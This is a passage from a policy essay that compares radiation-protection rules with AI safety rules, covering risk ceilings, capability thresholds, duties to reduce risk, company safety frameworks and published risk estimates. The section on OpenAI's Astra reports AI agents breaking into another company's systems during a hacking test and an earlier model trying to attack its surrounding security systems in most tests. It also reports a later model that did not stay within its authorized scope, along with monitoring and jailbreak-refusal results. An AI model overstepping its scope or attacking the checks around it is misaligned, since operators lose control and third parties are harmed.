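Voluntary programmes would do the most to make the test hard to interpret. *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (Nuclear News, 2026) notes that current licence holders could change their programmes but would not have to. If most change nothing, doses will stay low whether or not the duty originally caused the programmes. A company that built its procedures to satisfy inspectors in the 1990s may keep them out of habit, and any decline might take years to appear as managers retire and budgets tighten.

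The National Law Review points out that ALARA may also appear in licence conditions, technical specifications and contracts, so some plants could remain legally bound by it after the general rule had gone. Researchers would need to find out which plants had removed these commitments and compare them with those that had not. The plants that removed them would probably be the ones where ALARA had cost most, so they might not represent the rest.

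The change also has no clear starting date, because the NRC had already stopped counting ALARA failures in its inspection grades in August 2026. Outages that autumn were the first with weaker enforcement of the duty. If doses rise between then and the final rule, a study that started from the rule's effective date would miss part of the effect.

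## Ceilings, thresholds and reduction duties in AI safety rules

Most rules for the most powerful AI models require a developer to add safeguards once a model can do something dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Developers call the level of ability that triggers the safeguards a capability threshold. The rules have no close equivalent of the radiation dose limit or of the duty to go below it.

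A rule could also set a risk ceiling, which would forbid a developer from proceeding if the probability of a specified harm exceeded a stated figure. Or it could impose a reduction duty, which would require the developer to keep lowering a risk even after judging it acceptable. Numerical ceilings for AI are still proposals, and reduction duties exist only in partial form within other rules.

### Proposals for a numerical ceiling

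*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) observed that AI companies did not seem to use risk ceilings when deciding what to build and release. Companies that had defined what was too dangerous to release had done so by capability. Drawing on other industries, the paper distinguishes two ways to use a ceiling. A developer can use it directly, by comparing a model's estimated risk with the ceiling, or indirectly, for example to work out which capabilities should trigger safeguards.

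Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government sets a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 per year on the chance that someone causes a pandemic with a model's help. Analysts think that 100 people a year will try, and that the model would give each of them an extra 1 in 100,000 chance of success. The total risk is then 1 in 1,000 per year, ten times the ceiling, so the developer must either remove the ability or stop nine attempts in ten. But nobody has good data on how many people will try, and if the number is ten instead of 100, the model just meets the ceiling with no safeguards.

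Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has suggested a ceiling on the risk of human extinction. In an interview published as *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he argued that if a 1 in 10 million chance per year of a nuclear meltdown is acceptable, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. Shortform's summary (2025) of a podcast he recorded around the same time also gives 1 in 100 million, as an annual figure. He told NDTV that governments should set acceptable levels "for each type of consequence", which would mean a separate ceiling for, say, a large cyberattack.

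Russell's figures are less strict than they seem. With 8 billion people alive, a 1 in 100 million annual chance of extinction amounts to 80 expected deaths a year, before counting future generations. Russell also relies on judgement when he sets the acceptable probability of extinction only 10 to 100 times lower than that of a meltdown. If a meltdown killed 1,000 people and the acceptable probability fell in proportion to the deaths, the ceiling for extinction would be about 1 in 80 trillion a year.

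He also said that today's AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous". Multiplying his ceilings by those factors gives a present risk of about 0.1% a year. According to the same interview, the heads of Google and Anthropic had put the chance of catastrophe from AI at 10% and 25%. Those estimates cover more harms than extinction and have no time limit, but even 10% spread over twenty years is about 0.5% a year. They are also personal guesses, so they can't show whether a particular model meets a ceiling.

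Testing couldn't show it either. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in 100 million trials, a developer would need to run about 300 million trials without a failure. Nuclear engineers estimate such small probabilities by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. AI developers have no comparable failure rates for a model that deceives its operators.

### The European code of practice

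The European Union's code comes closest to a ceiling. Companies can follow it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers "systemic risk", the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The chapter's drafters assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

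Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a company must describe and justify in advance how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. It then assesses the model and may "only proceed" with development, release or use if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, and assess it again.

The code doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies choose that level themselves, but that having to define it beforehand keeps them from adjusting it to suit a particular release. The protection is only partial, because a company can revise its criteria between releases, though it must record its reasons and give the EU's AI Office the new version within five business days.

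A company also does not have to express the risk as a number and can use a word such as "moderate" or "critical" instead. For the risks named in the code, a company must define its tiers "in terms of model capabilities" and may add estimates of risk, so a probability ceiling alone would not comply.

The company must also leave a safety margin, which has to allow for three problems:

- the model may become more capable after the assessment;
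- the tests may have failed to bring out everything it can do;
- users may get around the safeguards.

The code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but does not specify a size. Anthropic's experience suggests why a figure would be hard to set. Its first safety policy called for a sixfold buffer, so that a model would still lack a dangerous capability after much more scaling. In 2024 the company admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer, and it dropped the figure because the science of testing could not support such precision.

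Once a risk is acceptable, the code doesn't directly require a company to reduce it further. But each company must keep its safety framework "state-of-the-art" and reassess it at least once a year. If other developers find better methods, a company may have to adopt them even though its own risk hasn't changed. This would push risk down over time, but only as fast as the rest of the industry improved.

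However, the code exempts a company from protecting a model against theft if anyone can already download a more capable one. A thief would gain little from stealing such a model, but the exemption also means that one developer can lower the security required of others by publishing a model.

### The companies' own frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a few kinds of dangerous capability, including biological and chemical ones. When a model reaches a threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* is its public summary for the European code and also covers a Californian law.

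The word "sufficiently" leaves a lot to the company's judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the sections on safeguards give no level of assurance and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

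Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework follows the same pattern, with "critical capability levels" at which extra protection is needed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), which compares companies' policies with the European code, lists version 3.0 of the framework, from September 2025.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, once a model could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" its existing protections. It recommends that every developer make a strong argument that such people "will not become significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe, which limits added risk but doesn't set a number.

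| Rule | Operative words | Type of demand |
|---|---|---|
| European code | The company may "only proceed" if risks are "acceptable" | A ceiling that the company chooses, mostly expressed through capabilities |
| OpenAI's framework | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Safeguards at a capability threshold |
| Anthropic's policy, if it is clearly ahead of competitors | "a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained" | Delay at a capability threshold until the argument can be made |
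| Anthropic's policy, if a competitor has a better safeguard at similar cost | "a significant effort to meet or exceed that performance standard" | Further reduction, up to what a competitor has achieved |

### What OpenAI did when Astra crossed a threshold

An employer must stop exposing a worker who reaches the dose limit, but a developer whose model reaches a capability threshold can usually continue if it adds safeguards. In this respect, a capability threshold resembles the Department of Energy's 20 mSv control level, above which work can continue with approval. The threshold is based on what the model could do if someone misused it or it acted against instructions, and the remaining risk depends on how well the safeguards work.

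OpenAI's Astra model shows how this works in practice. On August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the threshold for the most dangerous hacking abilities. On September 1 it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

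1. Without human help, it can find unknown security flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and write working attacks that use them.
2. Given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish.

In tests by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer running it. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

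OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks, including part of Astra's. The pause followed an incident earlier that summer in which other OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. OpenAI held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the biggest on August 28, after tightening security around it.

The company then announced that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. It planned to limit the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first, and to run monitors that could stop the model if it seemed to be acting without authorization. AFP reported in *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the rollout began on September 3.

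OpenAI supported its decision with test results. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests that simulated the original hacking exercise, and Astra never did.

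These are large improvements, but they don't show how likely a disaster is, and OpenAI judged the risk low enough without giving a figure for it. The 8.5% of requests that Astra did not refuse would still have to get past OpenAI's other filters, but the company didn't say how many would. Finding no attempts to cheat doesn't rule out cheating either, because even 300 tests without a failure would be compatible with a true rate of about 1%.

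By contrast, OpenAI shelved the public release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope.

Together the two decisions suggest that OpenAI cares more about whether it can control a model than about the model's capability. It released Astra at the highest cyber threshold because it trusted the safeguards, one of which was Astra's own tendency to stay within its scope. GPT-6.1 Astra failed to stay within its scope. It is unclear from the press account whether the framework required OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra or OpenAI's managers chose to.

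### Anthropic's conditions for stopping

Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that commitment with looser conditions that depend on its competitors.

Anthropic's reason was that the danger to society comes from all developers together. If one company stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, it argued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. It still recommends strict standards for the whole industry, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

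The policy now requires a delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. Roughly, a model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if it helps to double the pace of AI progress.

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If no competitor will have such a model soon, Anthropic will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The obligation ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
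- **Every competitor is careful.** If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Neither condition applies if a careless competitor is close behind, which is the situation that originally worried Anthropic. The company says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases, and Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. But if it goes ahead mainly because competitors pose similar risks, the policy only requires it to explain its reasoning and get approval from its board and the trust that helps oversee the company.

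Holden Karnofsky, who had pushed for the change, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. He accepted that readers could easily have seen the policy as "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for that impression. A commenter on LessWrong replied that the old text had read as an unconditional promise, which made the change "massive".

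Anthropic changed the rule before it had required a pause, so nobody can know whether the company would have obeyed it. The episode does show that a promise to stop is easiest to keep when stopping wouldn't harm the company. Stopping does more harm when competitors are close, and the company can then withdraw its promise, whereas an employer can't raise the radiation dose limit it has to follow.

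A company that writes its own rule also decides when the rule applies. Two weeks before it rewrote its policy, Anthropic concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model did not cross the old policy's threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and needed "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It has since revised the new policy's version of that threshold twice. Under the July 2026 wording, a model that greatly sped up AI research would not cross the threshold if overall progress stayed constant because other sources of progress were slowing down. Anthropic's reason is sensible, since it wants to catch the start of runaway acceleration, but an outsider can't easily tell whether a new definition is better or just more convenient for the company.

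### Proposals to borrow ALARP

Engineers in other industries often use ALARP, the British duty to reduce risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The international standard IEC 31010 describes it as one method for deciding how much risk to tolerate, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). The paper contrasts this with AI developers' reliance on capability thresholds and, increasingly, on "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to a baseline. Developers choose different baselines, including human performance.

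The paper warns that shifting baselines can hide a rise in total risk. If each new model were allowed to be 10% riskier than the riskiest one already available, the risk could be 2.6 times as high after ten releases, even though every developer had passed its own test. A reduction duty would avoid this, because it would require each developer to do what it still could at reasonable cost to reduce risk, whatever its competitors had released.

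*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) comes closer to proposing ALARP for the most powerful models. Safety engineers usually rate a hazard by combining its probability with its severity. If they treat extinction as infinitely severe, even a negligible probability makes the risk infinite, and the rating can't guide a decision. The paper suggests that ALARP eases this problem, because a developer could deploy a system once the cost of reducing the risk further was grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

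But ALARP can't do that if the severity is infinite, since no cost would then be disproportionate. The developer has to put a finite value on the harm. At the $12.6 million value of a statistical life given earlier, cutting the annual chance of extinction by 1 in a million would prevent 8,000 expected deaths a year, worth about $100 billion. Almost any safeguard that achieved this would be worth buying. It would be harder to tell whether a given safeguard had reduced the probability by 1 in a million or not at all.

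ALARP is easier to apply to narrower uses of AI than to superintelligence, because there is no established method of building superintelligence to compare a new one with. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) applies ALARP to complex models, including neural networks, in safety-critical engineering, where an engineer can compare the expected harm and benefit of a new model with those of the established method it would replace.

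Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' better safeguards is the nearest thing to ALARP in the company frameworks. It applies when a competitor's safeguard significantly reduces one of the main risks and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost. Anthropic doesn't have to delay a model while it catches up, and the promise doesn't cover a cheap safeguard that no competitor has tried.

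## Whether a ceiling on AI risk would bind

Dose limits rarely determine what a typical reactor worker receives, while the practice of reducing doses below the limits has probably lowered the average a good deal. A reduction duty for AI might likewise matter more than a risk ceiling, but only if AI resembles radiation in the ways that produced this result. The dose record suggests four conditions, though this list is an inference from the record and not an established test:

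- Typical risk is already below the ceiling. American workers with a measurable dose average about 3% of the limit.
- People can measure exposure. A worker's badge gives a dose that an inspector can compare with the limit.
- Reductions are available at a known price. A planner can work out that shielding a valve costs $2,500 per person-rem avoided.
- Someone checks the effort. Inspectors and industry bodies ask what a plant could have done better.

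### Published estimates of catastrophic risk

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts in May and June 2026 for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The median expert put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progressed slowly and 1% if it progressed rapidly. By 2100, the estimates were 2% and 10%.

People who have argued at length about the size of AI risk still disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people with opposing views. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly forecasters with strong track records, put it at 0.12%.

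Some individuals have given much higher estimates. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of extinction within three years at 70% without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

Spreading each estimate evenly over the years it covers gives a yearly risk to compare with a ceiling of, say, 1 in 10,000. The comparison is crude because the risk would presumably change as AI improved, and the estimates cover somewhat different disasters.

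| Source of the estimate | Estimate | Rough yearly equivalent | Compared with 1 in 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics in the collaboration | 0.12% by 2100 | 1 in 60,000 | About a sixth |
| Median expert, slow AI progress | 0.08% by 2030 | 1 in 5,600 | About twice |
| Median expert, rapid AI progress | 1% by 2030 | 1 in 450 | 22 times |
| Concerned group in the collaboration | 20% by 2100 | 1 in 340 | 30 times |
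| Marcus Williams | 70% within three years | 1 in 3 | 3,300 times |

The highest yearly estimate of AI risk is about 20,000 times the lowest, while the four ways of averaging American workers' radiation doses differed by a factor of three. Most of the AI risk estimates are above the ceiling, so nobody can assume that typical AI risk is already below it.

Other well-known estimates have no end date, so they can't be converted to a yearly rate. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher,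 as giving a 20% chance that AI "turns out catastrophic".

Whether a ceiling binds also depends on how high the government sets it. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, suggests capping each company's existential risk at, for example, 1% a month. Three companies at that cap would together create a risk of about 30% a year. Only Williams's estimate in the table is higher. The group admits that its cap is "enormously high" next to the American aviation standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. It chose the figure because it thinks full-speed development might carry a 75% risk over 18 months, and that the US could cut this only to about 40% while staying ahead of China.

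### Measuring the risk

No instrument measures the chance of a catastrophe, and any estimate depends heavily on what counts as one event. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that an AI system may be unlikely to cause harm in any one interaction but likely to cause some harm over a year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one interaction in a trillion causes a serious accident and that people have a billion interactions a day. The chance of at least one accident in a year is then about 31%. The same system could therefore meet a ceiling set per interaction and exceed one set per year.

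Whether a ceiling would bind depends just as much on the size of the disaster it covers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. On average, the experts gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if current practices continued. The figure for dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, was 21.5%. The median expert in a Forecasting Research Institute survey gave a far lower estimate for 2030, 1% or less, but that survey asked about disasters that kill over 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues counted more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic. Their averages are also more influenced by extreme answers than a median would be, and they warn that the results summarize beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

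Cybercrime is easier to measure because it happens every day. Even so, in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) start from an uncertain estimate of worldwide damage, $500 billion a year with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were only $16.6 billion. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to support any numerical threshold.

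### The price of a reduction

AI developers know how much computing power and staff time a safeguard takes, but not how much catastrophic risk it removes. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) builds an economic model around this gap and observes that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

In Gan's main scenario, based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, the final model would be about 57 times more dangerous than the ceiling allows without any safety research. The developer would have to halve the danger almost six times. If it devoted all its computing power to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of at least 17 months. If research were half as productive, the work would take 34 months and miss the scenario's 30-month deadline for staying ahead of a rival. The regulator would have to promise a ceiling and a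 deadline before knowing how productive the research would be.

Gan's ceiling is close to 1% a month. A ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year is about 1,200 times stricter. To meet it, the risk would have to halve about ten more times, which would take another 30 months at the same rate. This extrapolation goes well beyond anything Gan tested, but it suggests that a strict ceiling could amount to a ban for several years if the risk is as high as the AI Futures Project fears.

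Developers mostly assess their own models under the rules described in the previous section. An outside reviewer would also have no accepted price, like the NRC's $7,300 per person-rem, for deciding whether a developer had done enough to reduce risk.

None of the four conditions clearly holds for the worst AI risks, but that doesn't settle whether a ceiling or a duty to reduce risk would matter more. If the risk is above the ceiling, enforcing the ceiling would matter a great deal. If nobody can measure the risk, a regulator can't tell whether to enforce the ceiling. Without a price for reductions, a developer with a duty to reduce risk can't tell when it has done enough. Without inspectors, a developer could ignore either rule.

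### A worked example

Suppose a government sets a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year on the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people. One expert puts the present risk at 1 in a million, another at 1 in 10,000 and a third at 1 in 100. If the first expert is right, the ceiling has no effect, but if the third is right, developers must cut the risk a hundredfold or stop.

A regulator could combine the estimates, as the AI Futures Project proposes to do with a weighted average from several outside assessors. The choice of average can then decide whether a developer complies. If 99 assessors say 1 in a million and one says 1 in 100, the mean is just over 1 in 10,000, which breaks the rule, while the median is 1 in a million, which easily meets it. A developer would have good reason to lobby over which assessors the government appointed and how it combined their answers.

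Under a duty to reduce risk, the amount worth spending depends on the change in risk. The cut of 1 in a million a year discussed earlier avoids 8,000 expected deaths. At $10 million per life, that justifies spending up to $80 billion a year, whether the risk started at 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000.

The value placed on each life is open to dispute. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal analysis of whether courts could stop a physics experiment that might destroy the Earth, values the world's population at $5 million per life, which would halve the justified spending to $40 billion. Values based on American wages may also be too high for people with lower incomes, and at $1 million per life the justified spending falls to $8 billion. Counting future generations would raise the figure. *The Black Hole Case* also considers a value of $129,000 per year of life. At that value, with a steady population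 of 8 billion, counting the next thousand years without discounting would make the same cut in risk worth about $1 trillion.

A safeguard is more likely to remove a share of the risk than a fixed amount. The next table shows the value of a safeguard that removes 1% of the yearly risk.

| Yearly risk before the safeguard | Is the ceiling met? | Expected deaths avoided per year | Worth at $1 million per life | Worth at $5 million | Worth at $10 million |
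|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | Yes, easily | 80 | $80 million | $400 million | $800 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | Only just | 8,000 | $8 billion | $40 billion | $80 billion |
| 1 in 100 | No, by a factor of 100 | 800,000 | $800 billion | $4 trillion | $8 trillion |

The risk estimate changes the answer by a factor of 10,000, while the valuation changes it by a factor of ten. A safeguard that costs $50 million a year is worth buying in every case, so a regulator could require it without settling the experts' dispute, but one that costs $100 billion a year is worth buying only if the risk is near 1 in 100. For expensive measures, such as a long pause, a duty to reduce risk therefore depends on the size of the risk, which is unknown, just as the ceiling does.

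Multiplying lives by dollars also becomes unrealistic at the bottom of the table, where the sums approach a noticeable share of world output. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) avoids this problem by estimating how much of its consumption a society would give up. It finds that society should be willing to pay at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid existential risk, even if that risk is at the low end of AI experts' estimates. If AI raised economic growth to 30% a year, a single, immediate risk of extinction would be acceptable in the paper's model only if it were below 0.28%. These results depend on the paper's assumptions about growth and aversion to risk, but they support the view that large spending on safety can be justified even if the estimated risk is not high.

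### The case for a reduction duty

The best argument for a reduction duty is that a regulator can compare safeguards without knowing the probability of disaster. If one filter lets through 41% of attacks and another lets through 8.5% of the same attacks, the second is better whether the yearly risk is 1 in a million or 1 in 100. A developer can install the better filter now, even though it can't show by testing that its model meets a very low ceiling.

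Research on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, gives this argument some support. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) concludes that numerical confidence is most useful for comparisons and "what if" studies, and is unlikely to be trustworthy as an absolute value because experts often have to supply the numbers from judgement.

Waiting for better measurement could also take too long. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) writes that a mature understanding of AI risks could easily take decades, and recommends that companies adopt imperfect practices early and keep revising them. His examples are commitments to add safeguards at capability thresholds, so he is not arguing for ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable), but his reasoning fits a duty that tightens as better safeguards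 appear.

Like a dose limit, a ceiling would also leave a lot of worthwhile risk reduction undone. A risk of exactly 1 in 10,000 a year would meet the ceiling but still mean 800,000 expected deaths a year, and the developer would have no further obligation to reduce them.

A government could set a much lower ceiling instead. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, which discusses the risk from a particle collider, considers requiring the probability of catastrophe to be far below 1 in a quadrillion a year. It acknowledges that this would be too strict according to some cost-benefit analyses. No AI developer could show that it met such a limit, so enforcing the limit would probably mean banning the technology.

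Supporters of a duty to reduce risk still have to say when the risk is low enough. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) objected to a draft requirement to reduce risks from high-risk systems "as far as possible", because the amount of risk society bore would then depend on a vaguely defined state of the art. It preferred ALARP, which takes cost into account. Critics of ALARA make a similar complaint.

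### The case for a ceiling

A reduction duty governs how a developer carries out an activity, so it may never require the developer to stop. Suppose a developer has taken every affordable step and the yearly risk is still 1 in 100. The developer has met the duty and, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* accepts, might deploy the system anyway, but a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 would forbid that.

ICRP's system covers this case with the dose limit and the principle of justification, under which an activity should do more good than harm. A law that borrowed only optimization from radiation protection would leave out both.

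Competition makes the omission more serious. Reactor owners often save money by reducing dose, because well-planned repairs also shorten outages. But an AI developer that spends an extra three months on safety may lose customers to a rival. Under a reduction duty, it could try to argue that the cost of losing them made the delay not reasonably practicable, but a ceiling doesn't allow that argument. Saeri and colleagues found that experts ranked competitive dynamics among the five most severe AI risks, with a 16.6% chance of catastrophe within five years.

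Setting a ceiling in advance also keeps a company from adjusting it to suit a release, but *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that a ceiling gives the company a reason to underestimate risk. The paper suggests breaking a scenario into steps and having separate assessors estimate the probability of each. For a biological attack, one assessor might estimate the chance that a model helps someone obtain materials, and another the chance that it helps them release the weapon. Neither would know whether the combined estimate was above the ceiling.

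The paper recommends that companies use ceilings mainly to help set capability thresholds, and that neither companies nor regulators rely on risk estimates alone until the estimates improve. This is a reason for caution about the strongest case for a ceiling. Most estimates in the earlier table exceed 1 in 10,000 a year, but they are opinions about AI as a whole. A regulator would need evidence about a particular company's model before ordering the company to stop.

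Many industries use both rules. In Britain's nuclear industry, according to the same paper, a member of the public's yearly risk of death is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between the two, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. These figures are for the death of one person, so they would be very lenient if applied to the death of everyone. In the worked example, a regulator using them for AI would not know which rule applied, because the three experts' estimates range from the bottom of the middle band to far above its top.

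### Working levels for AI

Radiation planners rely mostly on dose constraints and other working levels that someone can check on the job. A government could take the same approach to AI by requiring particular safeguards or test results.

A regulator would first have to divide the ceiling among developers, since the same people face the risk from all of them. With a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year and five developers, each could have a share of 1 in 50,000. These shares would resemble dose constraints. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a similar division within a single AI system, using a risk budget that limits how much risk each component may contribute.

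The next step would be to turn a share into a test result. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues estimate expected harm by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance that each succeeds and the damage from a success. They subtract the harm that would have happened without AI and adjust for how widely the developer releases the model.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that offering a model to the public online would lead to 1,000 extra attacks a year, of which 2% succeed and cause $20 million of damage each. The expected harm is $400 million a year. Suppose also that letting anyone download the model would triple the harm to $1.2 billion. A common threshold of $500 million would then allow the online service but forbid the download unless the developer reduced the harm enough. Other developers would have to pass the same test, which is why Anterola and colleagues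 think common minimum thresholds could prevent a race to the bottom. Anterola and colleagues would still let any company set itself a stricter threshold.

Their figures for cyber risk are illustrative, and much of the calculation rests on assumptions. But an auditor could repeat the tests and challenge each assumption separately, which is harder to do with a single opinion about extinction.

Other working levels would not need an estimate of harm. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies might have to devote at least 70% of their computing power to serving customers and 25% to safety research. They would have to publish the results of that research, which would make it harder to pass off ordinary development as safety work. Another proposal would let companies use an AI model in their own AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier.

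An auditor can check such rules more easily than a probability, but they may not reduce the risk enough. Gan explains that a rule on computing power fixes the pace of development, so the risk depends on how well safety research works, while a ceiling fixes the risk and lets the delay vary. A company could meet the 25% requirement with research that achieved nothing. Dose constraints have less of this problem, because employers can measure whether a plan lowered the dose.

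### Who could set and inspect the levels

According to CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, in the nuclear, aviation, food and drug industries, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, developers have to show that their products are safe enough, and outside inspectors check. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major jurisdiction has yet set acceptable failure rates for AI. It proposes setting these rates through public deliberation and having international standards bodies turn them into enforceable rules.

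Few researchers want AI companies to make this decision alone. In the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) of 166 experts, respondents generally agreed that several groups should set thresholds and that neither companies nor governments should do so alone. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, want academia and civil society to take part alongside government. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that without democratically chosen thresholds, developers decide how many deaths are acceptable.

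Inspectors would need much more access than a customer has. The AI Futures Project wants outside assessors to have the same access as employees. It warns that companies would press assessors for favourable results and that a government could misuse subjective risk assessments to punish a company it disliked. A rule about computing power would be harder to misuse this way because it would apply equally to every leading company.

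Anthropic has circulated a draft US law that would create some of this machinery. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, developers would have to test their models, publish the findings and let independent evaluators routinely review the models. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the evaluators would come from a Commerce Department register, and that developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent threat would have 72 hours to tell the department, which could ask a federal judge to suspend the model.

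The threat would have to be an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. That resembles an emergency stop more than a yearly ceiling. A model with a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe in the next year might not count as an imminent threat, even though its risk would be 100 times the ceiling in the worked example. The press accounts also don't mention any power to make a developer add a cheap safeguard it had neglected, whereas NRC inspectors could demand this at Callaway.
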